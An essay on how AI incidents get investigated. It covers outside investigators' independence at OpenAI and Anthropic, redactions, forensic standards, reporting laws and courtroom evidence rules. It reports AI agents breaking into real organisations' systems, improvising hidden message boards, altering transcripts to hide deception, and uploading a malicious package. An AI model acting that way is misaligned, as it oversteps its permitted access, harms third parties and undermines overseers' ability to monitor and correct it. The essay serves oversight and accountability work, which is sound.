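Anthropic and UK AISI have both investigated incidents in tests they ran themselves. They already knew the models' instructions and how the tests were supposed to work, which the outsiders at OpenAI had to learn by asking. Anthropic and UK AISI were also partly investigating their own decisions.

Anthropic found its three incidents when it reviewed its past evaluation runs in July 2026. According to one report, the review covered 141,006 runs and the incidents affected three organisations. The METR and Redwood investigators studied one event in depth, and their scope did not include whether it was part of a wider pattern. A review of past runs can show whether there is such a pattern, at least for the kind of behaviour the reviewers look for.

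In a review this large, if an automated search wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless runs, somebody would have to examine about 141 false alarms to find a handful of real cases. A stricter search would produce fewer false alarms but might miss a real break-in. The true number of organisations could therefore be higher than the three Anthropic knows about.

UK AISI's report of August 2026 covers 122 runs. With so few, people can examine each one much more closely, but rare behaviour may not appear. Behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs has a 29% chance of being absent from all 122, by the replay formula (0.99¹²²). In 141,006 runs, behaviour that occurs only once in 10,000 would appear about 14 times.

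Wijk and colleagues cite the institute's report when they note that other companies' agents have improvised message boards too. If so, OpenAI's accidental message board in May can't fully explain what happened there. Agents may tend to improvise message boards when they have a shared place to write and a task they can't finish, whoever trained them.

METR has also catalogued 44 incidents, and a catalogue like that needs a way to grade them. Harm alone would be a poor measure. OpenAI's agents and Anthropic's models all broke into real organisations, but many of OpenAI's agents wrote that they were going beyond their task, while Claude's instructions described a simulation. Separate grades for harm, what the model knew and the strength of the evidence would record that difference. An investigator who later discovered an altered transcript could then lower the evidence grade without changing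 the harm grade.

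## How independent can an investigator be of the company involved?

Wijk and colleagues published a damning account of OpenAI's agents. But OpenAI had agreed to their questions, supplied their evidence and decided which confidential details they could publish. Even if investigators in that position are free to reach any conclusion, they may miss important ones because they don't have access to the evidence for them.

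### The terms at OpenAI

The investigators reached their agreement with OpenAI on July 29, 2026, and started work that evening. They were to find out which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the ExploitGym test contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI requested the question about the test. METR had proposed versions of the other six in a blog post the day before the agreement.

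OpenAI set the start date as June 26, when it says a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory, the package server, and the end date as July 13, when it says the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened. The investigators had no mandate to confirm the claim about Artifactory.

The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned fixes. Most of what OpenAI might be blamed for was therefore out of scope. OpenAI disclosed some of this information anyway, but didn't ask Wijk and colleagues to check it.

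#### What the investigators could publish

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the high-level scope and terms of the engagement. It limited the public report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning, although the private version had more than 100. The investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked the passages they weren't sure they had understood. Readers can't check the paraphrases against the originals, which matters when they are judging what an agent knew.

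Some redactions also affect the numbers. The investigators calculated that 7.5% of the agents' activity was missing because their containers had reset. They thought this was too high and settled on 3–4%, but OpenAI redacted their reasons. The lower figure may well be right, but outsiders can't check the reasoning behind it.

The investigators did get one useful protection. A statement at the top of their report says that OpenAI removed nothing important beyond what the text describes.

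OpenAI also commented on drafts four times in August. In response, Wijk and colleagues made corrections and changed the structure, emphasis and tone. A company can catch errors this way, particularly in an investigation done so quickly. But changes of emphasis are harder to judge than corrections, because readers can't see the earlier versions.

#### Money and goodwill

METR took no fee, but it accepted the roughly $400,000 worth of computing used in the analysis. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and uses free tokens from AI companies for its research and engineering. If METR lost a developer's goodwill, it could therefore lose free tokens as well as the chance to investigate the next incident.

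Wijk and colleagues are unusually open about this pressure. They write that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive claims. Their admission is a good reason to trust their honesty, but readers still can't tell which passages would have been different without the pressure.

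### Should it count as an independent investigation?

One objection is that OpenAI could take credit for an outside inquiry while controlling what the outsiders examined. In most industries, people would hesitate to call an inquiry independent if its subject could edit the report. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story from October 2026, reports that experts worry about Anthropic and OpenAI choosing their own reviewers. A developer that dislikes one group's findings can invite a different group next time.

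Wijk and colleagues reply that bringing in outsiders early is very valuable, and that OpenAI was forthcoming while its own investigation was still under way. They call the exercise "an excellent precedent". The company answered their questions, supplied more than 1,000 unredacted transcripts and brought them back twice, although the original plan was for two days.

How the investigators got the fuller data supports both sides. On August 3, they sent OpenAI a detailed request for broader datasets, but offered to proceed without the data if they could describe the gap in their report. OpenAI chose that option, saying the data would take too long to assemble. In the next draft, the investigators warned that they might be missing important events, and OpenAI then provided most of the data they wanted.

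The investigators seem to have had some leverage because they could publish a limitation, and a company gains little from an outside report that says the evidence was incomplete. This worked because OpenAI was willing to cooperate. If it had refused, the investigators could only have described the gap in the evidence.

I would trust the report on what the agents did and wrote, where the evidence was broad and the findings were unflattering. It can't support a judgement of OpenAI's conduct, so it would be a mistake to cite it as clearing the company.

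### What METR had asked for

METR proposed that companies log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the access METR thought those researchers would need. The researchers got about half of that access at OpenAI.

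| What METR proposed | Received at OpenAI? |
|---|---|
| Run all the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Partly. They could use GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or environments for reconstructing the incident | Mostly. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many with small gaps |
| Interview staff | Yes. They spoke to nine researchers in some depth |
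| Search the training data, for example for similar incidents | No. The origin of the behaviour in training was out of scope |
| Retrain without parts of the data to test their effect, if possible | No |

The missing items are the ones that test causes and show whether a planned fix would deal with them.

OpenAI withheld the main model and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. It had a plausible reason, since running an agent that had just taken part in a large break-in is risky. But if nobody can run the model, nobody, including OpenAI, can test the explanation. As a compromise, a small joint team could run it on an isolated machine.

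METR also accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner. The OpenAI engagement makes sense as that first stage, though nobody appears to have announced a next stage.

### Anthropic's agreement

On September 9, 2026, Anthropic announced an agreement for METR to investigate its incidents, with wide access to transcripts and staff. The two sides can extend the eight-week agreement, and Anthropic says METR can have as much time as it thinks necessary.

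The agreement also covers a fourth incident, which Anthropic missed in its July review. While gathering material for METR, Anthropic staff came across another set of transcripts in which the model had internet access. One showed an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaking into other organisations' systems in January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no further cases as serious.

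METR had therefore improved the evidence before publishing anything. Anthropic might have found the transcripts eventually, but preparing records for an outsider forces a company to check whether they are complete.

Anthropic also revised its own explanation of the incidents. In July, it described them as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept saying that it was in a simulation. After further experiments, it concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased, and said it should have been more careful about inferring what Claude believed from what Claude said. The revision shows that a company can reach an unwelcome conclusion about its own model. But the first explanation was more comfortable for the company, and the public had only that version for over a month.

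#### Publishing the evidence

Anthropic released the transcript of its most worrying incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public library. Anyone can now challenge the company's interpretation without asking for access. Publishing transcripts is an easy way to make an investigation more independent, though the company still chooses what to release.

A week before that release, Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, had complained that Anthropic failed to provide the logs he asked for or to say how often its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorised containers in the past year. He had sent his questions on August 10 and called the reply he received two weeks later "insufficient". A letter from a single member of Congress doesn't compel a company to answer.

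METR doesn't seem to have published its findings on the incidents yet. The first eight weeks would have ended in early November if they began when Anthropic announced the agreement. METR published a report about Anthropic on November 5, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* makes clear that this report is separate from the incident investigation.

### Evaluators inside the company

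Outsiders who arrive after an incident spend much of their time learning how the company works, whereas an embedded evaluator is already there. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on September 12 to bring in embedded evaluators, and on October 15 the company announced that six METR employees had started.

The independent evaluators working at Anthropic have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. Anthropic says its evaluators should own no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

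METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's approval. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) explains that Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. These terms are an improvement on OpenAI's. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both companies were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish.

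Only METR has this level of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish them. Anthropic plans a middle tier in which evaluators would get more information and could publish without approval.

OpenAI has promised to take a similar approach, as UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* notes, but there is no public sign that its evaluators have started.

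#### Can six people do it?

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks, though it admits the comparison isn't perfect. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against the company. He argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established procedure, whereas six researchers will struggle just to keep up with the documents. In the same article, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomes the move as "exactly the type of oversight" people had wanted.

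Six people can't review everything Anthropic does, but if they already know its systems, they could investigate one incident much faster than newcomers. They could also ask for short-lived evidence before it disappeared. The bigger difference from banking is that a bank can't choose its examiner or end the arrangement.

Embedded evaluators could also have to investigate their own mistakes. If they had assessed a model as safe shortly before it caused an incident, they would have a reason to favour explanations in which nobody could have foreseen the incident. In that case, somebody else at METR, or preferably outside it, should lead the investigation.

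#### The redaction problem

METR's other recent work at Anthropic shows how much can depend on redactions. The same problem applies to incident reports, although none of this work is an incident investigation.

| Work | What METR saw | Anthropic's power over publication | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the misalignment section of a risk report, October 20 | The internal version of the report | Could veto the review or redact any part | Nothing |
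| Assessment of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, November 5 | Extensive internal data and staff interviews | Could redact any non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Embedded team, announced October 15 | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see | No veto; redactions in narrow categories | Too early to say |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that they didn't change any conclusions during Anthropic's publication review. A veto can still distort what the public learns, even if the company rarely uses it. If half of all reviews were critical and companies blocked half of those, two-thirds of the published reviews would be favourable, even with honest reviewers.

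In the research assessment, Anthropic had less formal power but removed much more, probably because METR had seen more sensitive material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions freely and includes a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what the missing evidence concerned, but they can't weigh it themselves.

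Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining what is driving the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap and worsen the risks, and that the information is also commercially sensitive.

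The safety argument for secrecy is reasonable, but a company would want secrecy anyway, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive influenced the decision. The obvious remedy is for someone other than the company to decide what stays secret.

Redaction rights haven't stopped METR from disagreeing with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

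### A public investigation board

The usual model for an investigator that companies can't choose or dismiss is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air crashes. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a similar board for algorithms in 2017.

The NTSB can subpoena documents and testimony, inspect records, and take and test wreckage. It determines the probable cause and recommends changes, but can't force anyone to make them. A board with the same powers over AI could have insisted on seeing OpenAI's message boards from May and June, and Casar's questions would have been harder to avoid.

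#### Separating the cause from the blame

The NTSB doesn't decide who is legally liable. US law also prevents people from using the board's report on an accident as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, although they can use factual material its investigators collected. The idea is that people will speak more openly if the board's conclusions can't be used against them in court.

If such a board investigated the clinic's case, the patient's lawyer could use the logs but would need another expert to say what they proved. The clinic and the vendor might cooperate more readily, and the patient would at least know what had gone wrong. But the facts alone could ruin a company's defence, so its lawyers would still be nervous.

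The NTSB also relies on the companies involved, because they know the aircraft best. Their engineers help gather facts but don't take part in the board's analysis, and the board excludes lawyers and insurers from the work. The board can remove a company that breaks the rules, as it did in 2018 when Tesla released unchecked information about a fatal crash involving its Autopilot system. OpenAI, by contrast, published its own account on the same day as the outside investigators.

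#### Trade secrets and model weights

Aviation investigators already have rules for part of the secrecy problem. The NTSB can publish a trade secret if public safety requires it, after giving the company a chance to object. It can't release cockpit voice recordings, but it publishes transcripts of the relevant parts. An AI board could likewise read all the chains of thought and quote the relevant parts. The number of quotations would then depend on the evidence rather than on a limit set by the company.

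Investigators can move a wrecked plane to a guarded hangar, but taking a copy of a frontier model's weights would be riskier because the copy would be extremely valuable to thieves and rival governments. It would be safer for the board to order the developer to preserve the weights, then send its investigators to run the model on the developer's isolated machines. The developer would still control much of the equipment, so the board would need its own engineers to check that the investigators were running the right model.

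The board would also have to decide which incidents to investigate. Air accidents are fairly easy to recognise, because somebody is hurt or an aircraft is badly damaged. Many AI incidents cause little visible harm, and the company may be the only one that knows about them. Unless companies had a legal duty to report incidents, the board could investigate only those that companies chose to disclose or victims happened to notice.

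#### A board without the power to compel

The United States has tried a weaker version for cyberattacks. The Cyber Safety Review Board, set up under a 2021 presidential order, had no subpoena power and relied on companies to cooperate. Still, in 2024 it concluded that Microsoft could have prevented an intrusion into its email service, and it criticised the company for leaving an inaccurate explanation of the cause online for months.

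The government dismissed the board's members in January 2025, while they were investigating attacks on American telecoms companies. They were independent of the companies they investigated, but not of the government that appointed them. An AI board would need protection from both, particularly if it had to investigate a model the government was using.

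## What standards must a finding meet?

An independent investigator can still produce a finding that nobody can rely on. If the clinic's patient sues, the other side's lawyers will look for gaps in the evidence and for tests that their own expert can't repeat. A regulator may also want a report within days, long before the investigator has finished.

### What digital forensics already requires

Investigators of ordinary computers work from a few well-known documents. RFC 3227, a 2002 guideline from the Internet Engineering Task Force, recommends collecting the most volatile evidence first and recording who handled it. SP 800-86, published by the US standards agency NIST in 2006, divides the work into collection, examination, analysis and reporting. The international standard ISO/IEC 27037 covers how to handle digital evidence before analysis, and ISO/IEC 27043 covers the whole investigation,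 including how an organisation should prepare for one.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun think these documents are still a sound basis but don't describe weights, prompts, retrieved documents or tool-call records in detail. Adding those items to a checklist would be fairly easy. The harder problem is that some of the assumptions behind the standards don't hold for AI systems.

#### Repeatability and stable copies

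Under ISO/IEC 27037, an examiner should be able to get the same result again with the same tools, and another examiner should be able to get it with different tools. Two people who copy the same disk should get copies with identical hashes, but if they replay the clinic's case, they will probably get different outputs even if neither makes a mistake.

A standard for AI could compare failure rates instead. Suppose the fault really appears in 10% of runs and each examiner runs 200 replays. The difference between their two rates has a standard deviation of

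√(2 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 200) = 0.03

The two examiners' rates would be within 6 percentage points of each other about 95% of the time. One could report 8% and the other 13% without either having made a mistake, but 5% and 15% would need an explanation.

Two examiners' results can be compared only if both tested the same model. With a commercial model, even two tests on the same day may not be comparable, because providers can route requests to different models without telling the customer. The nearest substitute for a forensic disk copy would be for the provider to preserve the version involved and let experts from both sides run it.

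#### Known error rates

A laboratory can check a disk-copying tool on a disk whose contents it already knows. To check a method of explaining AI behaviour, researchers would need many incidents whose causes they already know. *AuditBench* comes close with its 56 models, but it tests whether an auditor can find a hidden tendency, which is easier to set up than a realistic incident with a known cause.

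The test set would also have to be large. If an investigator named the right cause in 38 of 40 cases, the observed error rate would be 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 17%.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun conclude that AI forensics lacks standards, tools and trained investigators as mature as those for disks and memory. Until that changes, each investigator has to choose details such as the number of replays and defend the choice. The gap also helps anyone who wants to avoid blame, because randomness can provide what Dehghantanha and Homayoun call "plausible deniability". The clinic's vendor could dismiss the order as a rare random failure, and the clinic would need a credible failure rate to dispute that.

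### Laws that require records and reports

The EU's AI Act will require some of the records that investigators need. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Four articles matter most to an investigator:

- Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically, in enough detail for someone to trace risky situations and reconstruct how it worked.
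- Article 19 requires the provider to keep those logs. The Act as adopted in 2024 sets a minimum of six months.
- Article 26 requires an organisation that uses the system to keep the logs it controls, and to inform the provider and the authorities of a serious incident.
- Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities. If the clinic couldn't reach its provider, this duty would fall on the clinic.

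Six months may be too short if an injury comes to light late.

Article 73 also applies a familiar forensic rule to providers: during its investigation, a provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authorities. A well-meant repair can easily have that effect, as OpenAI's rebuild of Artifactory did when it wiped the agents' message board.

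#### When the EU duties begin

Most of these duties don't apply yet. In July 2026, the EU published the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) describes as an attempt to simplify the rules. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, of the AI Act will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. If the clinic's assistant counted as a medical device, the later date would probably apply.

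Articles 12, 19 and 26 are in the postponed sections. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so postponing Chapter III doesn't by itself delay it. But Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those are also postponed, so it probably has little practical effect before December 2027. A regulator could interpret this differently.

Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", have had separate duties under Article 55 since August 2025. A voluntary Code of Practice specifies reporting deadlines and what a report should contain.

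#### What a report has to establish, and by when

California and New York have passed their own laws for developers of frontier models. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

| Law | Who reports | Deadline | What they must establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Usually 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | That the system caused the incident, or that there is a reasonable likelihood it did |
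| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Developer of a model with systemic risk | 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm | The chain of events and the model's part in it, with a root-cause analysis to follow |
| California, SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The date, what happened and why it qualifies as a "critical safety incident" |
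| New York, RAISE Act | Large developer of frontier models | 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred | That a qualifying incident occurred |

These deadlines mostly require an early account of what happened, which an investigator can often give from logs. Explaining the cause takes longer, and the law gives little guidance on how to do it. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that a draft of the EU's Code called for "root cause analysis", although the EU had not said how to conduct one or what information to base it on. A developer could therefore file on time with an explanation that no outsider could check.

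One type of incident in the California law requires a judgement about deception. A developer must report a model that uses deceptive techniques to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The developer has fifteen days to report, which is a short time to make that judgement. At OpenAI, investigators from METR and Redwood missed every altered transcript in their first search for deception.

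An ordinary prescription error probably wouldn't qualify under either state law, because both are aimed at catastrophic risks. The clinic's patient is more likely to get an explanation through a lawsuit.

### How a US court would test the evidence

Before an expert can testify in a US federal trial, the side calling the expert must show the judge that the testimony will probably meet the four conditions in Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The testimony must help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable methods, and apply those methods reliably to the case. For example, a well-designed replay of the wrong model version would fail the last condition.

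The committee that drafts the rules tightened Rule 702 in 2023. *Rule 702 Expert Testimony After the 2023 Amendments* says that too many judges had been treating their own check as a formality and leaving the rest to the jury. Overconfident forensic experts were another reason. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*, an insider's account, says its author was convinced by a report from the president's science advisers that something had to be done about "the sad state of forensic expert testimony".

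The committee's note, which the Federalist Society's *A Brief Guide to the 2023 Amendments* quotes, tells forensic experts not to claim complete certainty if their method is subjective. An article on the legal site JD Supra concludes that experts should also disclose the method's error rate. An AI investigator can immediately stop claiming complete certainty, but will usually have no overall error rate to disclose.

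#### The Daubert factors

Judges assess a method partly by the factors in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court case about whether a drug had caused birth defects. A method doesn't have to satisfy every factor. Counterfactual replay and chain-of-thought reading would probably fare as follows:

| Factor | Counterfactual replay | Reading the chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
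| Can others test the method, and have they? | Yes, if they can run the same model version | Partly. They can edit the reasoning and see whether the behaviour changes |
| Peer review and publication | Controlled experiments are well established; their use to find an AI agent's motive is recent | Researchers have studied it, and have found that the reasoning often omits what shaped the answer |
| Error rate | An expert can calculate the error due to chance, but not the error from differences between the replay and the incident | Unknown |
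| Standards for carrying it out | No agreed number of runs or choice of settings | No agreed way to select or interpret passages |
| General acceptance | Strong for comparing results after one change; weaker for inferring motives | Useful for suggesting explanations, but not enough to prove one |

A judge would probably admit a careful replay, especially if the other side had a chance to repeat it. An expert who quoted a line of the assistant's reasoning as proof of its intent would be easier to attack, since many specialists would say that such lines can mislead. The expert would do better to treat the line as a possible explanation and test it by replay, as researchers did with Kimi K2 Thinking.

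Some state courts, including New York's, mainly consider whether specialists generally accept a method. In those courts, the last row of the table would matter much more than the others, and a new way of inferring motives might be rejected even if it worked.

Secrecy could also cause trouble in court. Readers of a public report may accept redactions like OpenAI's, but a lawyer would want to question the expert about the missing reasoning. A court can let the other side's expert see confidential material without publishing it, which would solve much of the problem.

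#### From a failure rate to a single order

The judge may admit the replay, but it describes hundreds of runs, and the lawsuit concerns one order. In a civil case, the patient generally has to show that the alleged cause was more likely than not the actual cause.

Take the earlier example in which the assistant sends an unapproved order in 20 of 200 replays with the vendor's original system prompt and in 2 of 200 with a clearer one. If the clearer wording never causes an unapproved order that the original would have prevented, the share of such orders due to the original wording is

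(0.10 − 0.01) / 0.10 = 0.9

So there would be a 90% chance that the wording caused any particular unapproved order. Allowing for chance in the replays, the plausible range is about 58% to 98%, all of which is above one half.

Some American courts have similarly reasoned that if exposure to a toxic chemical more than doubles the risk of a disease, it more likely than not caused a given case among the people exposed. The wording multiplies the assistant's risk by ten, which by the same reasoning gives a 90% chance that it caused a given incident. But the 90% applies to the night of the incident only if the replay matches that night, and the clinic can't be sure it does if the provider may have changed the model since.

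#### Experts on automated systems

Experts have already had to explain automated systems to juries. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash involving Autopilot, its driver-assistance system (*Benavides v. Tesla*). The plaintiffs used data from the car's own computer to show what the system had detected before the crash. They also argued that Tesla had encouraged drivers to trust Autopilot too much.

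The clinic's patient could make similar arguments from the assistant's logs and the vendor's advertising. The patient's lawyers would find it harder to explain why a language model sent the order even though it had both the doctor's letter and the nurse rule. They might not need to explain this if they could persuade the jury that a safe system would have blocked the order regardless of the model's output.

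### When an AI produces the evidence

In *Agentic AI as Evidence*, a 2026 article for a consultancy, Riper advises investigators who "interview" an assistant about why it acted to use its answers only to find underlying records such as logs, prompts and approvals. The answers may be incomplete, or may give a reason made up afterwards that had nothing to do with the order.

Courts have a related problem with AI-generated evidence. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Furman (2026), the federal judge who chairs the committee, explains that Rule 702 covers an expert who relies on AI but doesn't clearly cover AI output that a party offers without an expert. The committee has drafted a new Rule 707 to close this gap.

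Rule 707 would probably have little effect on the assistant's own records. The order it sent to the pharmacy is one of the events in dispute, much like a letter sent by an employee, and nobody is offering it as an expert opinion. The rule would matter if the clinic had an AI agent analyse 1,000 transcripts, offered the results as proof that the vendor's assistants often skip approvals, and called as its only witness the technician who had started the agent.

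#### What the draft would require

The version that the committee revised in May 2026 would normally require an expert to explain how the AI system reliably produced the evidence. A draft note suggests what judges should consider:

- whether anyone has validated the process in circumstances similar to the case
- what records the system keeps and deletes, and whether others can reproduce or audit the output
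- whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it, and whether the other side can get access
- whether the other side knows enough about how and why the process works

If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the result. A party could overcome this presumption by having an expert describe the system's training and present studies that show a low error rate.

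The AI agents that read the transcripts at OpenAI would struggle to meet these criteria, given the errors the investigators found. The human investigators who checked the agents' work could testify as experts instead, but Rule 702 would then apply, and they would have to defend the parts they hadn't read.

#### Where the rule stands

Rule 707 is unlikely to take effect soon, if it ever does. The committee published a first version in August 2025. Many commenters thought its term "machine-generated" was too broad, and some thought the rule addressed a problem that didn't exist yet. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that parties were already using AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

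In May 2026, the committee decided to revise the rule and study it further. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that the rule could not take effect for more than three years. The committee heard from outside specialists on October 15. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that they had trouble separating "AI-generated" conclusions from ordinary uses of software. Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reports that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules by November 3.

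For now, judges have to use the existing rules, and they have decided little about experts who work with AI. Baker Botts says only a handful of courts have considered whether an expert's prompts can enter the record. Riper cites a February 2026 ruling in *United States v. Heppner* that legal privilege did not protect communications with an AI tool. An investigator who uses AI agents to read transcripts should therefore assume the other side will see each prompt, and avoid prompts such as "find evidence that the vendor is to blame", which would look very bad in court.

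### Grading each claim

A report with one overall verdict is easy to attack, because a single weak point can discredit everything in it. It is better to grade each claim separately. For the clinic, the central finding might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Access | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant sent the order without a nurse's approval | The assistant's tool-call record matches the pharmacy's own log, and neither system has an approval | Grey-box | High: over 95% |
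| The vendor's wording caused the unapproved order | Unapproved orders in 20 of 200 replays with the original wording and 2 of 200 with clearer wording; no proof that the model is unchanged | Grey-box | Moderate: 60–80% |
| The assistant knew it was breaking the nurse rule | A summary of its reasoning mentions the rule; the investigator hasn't tested whether it misunderstood the rule | Summary only; no access to the full reasoning or the weights | Low: 20–50% |

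The percentages are the investigator's judgement of how likely each claim is to be true. Writing them down prevents readers from interpreting "moderate" however they like. US intelligence agencies have a similar scale, on which "likely" means 55–80%. The second claim's percentage is lower than the 90% from the replay calculation because the investigator allowed for the possibility that the provider had changed the model.

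A report should state access and confidence separately, because an outsider with good records can be almost certain what a model did while a developer with all its weights may still be guessing why. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's financial example, the firm's report gives low confidence to the behaviour that outsiders observed, because the model has since changed. That seems too cautious if somebody kept reliable transcripts. A later update makes it harder to say why the assistant steered clients towards the fraudulent product, or whether it would do so again, but it doesn't cast doubt on whether it did.

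Separate grades also show what happens when somebody combines the claims. Suppose the patient's lawyer wants to argue that the vendor's wording led the assistant to break the rule knowingly. If the second claim is 70% likely, and the third is 40% likely when the second is true, the chance that both are true is

0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28

The lawyer's version is therefore probably false, although one of the claims behind it is probably true.

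The investigator should also state what would change each grade. Proof that the provider hadn't altered the model would raise the second grade. The third should fall if a replay with the nurse rule worded more plainly pointed to a misunderstanding. Neither result would affect the first claim, so the clinic could report the unapproved order to a regulator without waiting for them.

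## What should qualify someone to do this work?

The percentages in a report like the clinic's are the investigator's own judgement, so the clinic needs a reason to trust the investigator. At present it would struggle to find one, because anybody can offer to investigate AI incidents and the best-known certificates don't test whether someone can explain what a model did.

### What an investigator has to know

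The tasks require five kinds of knowledge. An investigator who lacks one of them can make a mistake that the other four won't reveal.

| Knowledge | A mistake it would prevent at the clinic |
|---|---|
| Machine learning | Reading a line of the assistant's reasoning as a confession |
| Security and log analysis | Concluding that the order came before the doctor's letter, because the pharmacy's log uses a different time zone from the clinic's |
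| Experimental design and statistics | Testing 20 explanations and blaming the one that stands out by chance |
| The field in which the system works, here medicine | Treating every "stop" as permanent, when doctors often pause a blood thinner before an operation and restart it afterwards |
| Evidence law | Emailing the vendor a guess about who is to blame, which the patient's lawyers later obtain |

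The statistical mistake is easy to make even with careful replays. Suppose the investigator tests 20 explanations, all of them wrong, and each test has a 5% chance of giving a positive result by luck. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The investigator would probably mistake something unrelated to the order for its cause. Repeating the successful test on fresh replays would usually expose the error. The investigator could also divide the threshold by the number of tests, which here means accepting only results that chance would produce less than 0.25% of the time.

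Few people could have all five kinds of knowledge. If one candidate in ten were an expert in each, and the skills were unrelated, only one in 100,000 would be an expert in all five. The skills do overlap, since many machine-learning researchers know statistics, but hardly any of them will also know how doctors manage blood thinners.

A team is therefore more realistic than a single expert. Companies already form mixed teams to audit AI systems, according to Exame. Members need to know enough about each other's fields to notice a problem. A security engineer doesn't have to know the correct dose of a blood thinner, but should realise that somebody needs to check it.

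A team can miss weak reasoning because each specialist may vouch for one part while nobody checks how the parts fit together. For example, a log analyst might show that a letter was in an AI assistant's retrieval store, and a machine-learning expert might then assume that the assistant had read it. One person should sign the whole report and be able to defend the links between its findings.

### What the existing certificates test

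Several organisations offer certificates that sound relevant:

| Credential | What it covers | Must the holder investigate a model's behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced in AI Audit, from ISACA, an association of IT auditors | AI governance and risk, AI operations, and audit tools and techniques, in a multiple-choice exam for people who already have an audit qualification | No |
| Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional, from the IAPP, a privacy association | How AI works, the laws and standards that apply to it, and how to govern its development and use, in a multiple-choice exam | No |
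| Lead auditor for ISO/IEC 42001, from various training companies | How to audit an organisation's system for managing AI, usually in a course of about five days with an exam | No |
| Certified Forensic Computer Examiner, from IACIS, an association of computer examiners | Recovering and interpreting evidence from ordinary computers, with practical problems and a written exam | No, but the holder must investigate a computer |

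ISACA's certificate is the closest in subject because its syllabus includes responding to AI incidents. A multiple-choice exam can test whether a candidate knows to preserve prompts, but not whether they would find the sentence in a long system prompt that led the assistant to skip the nurse.

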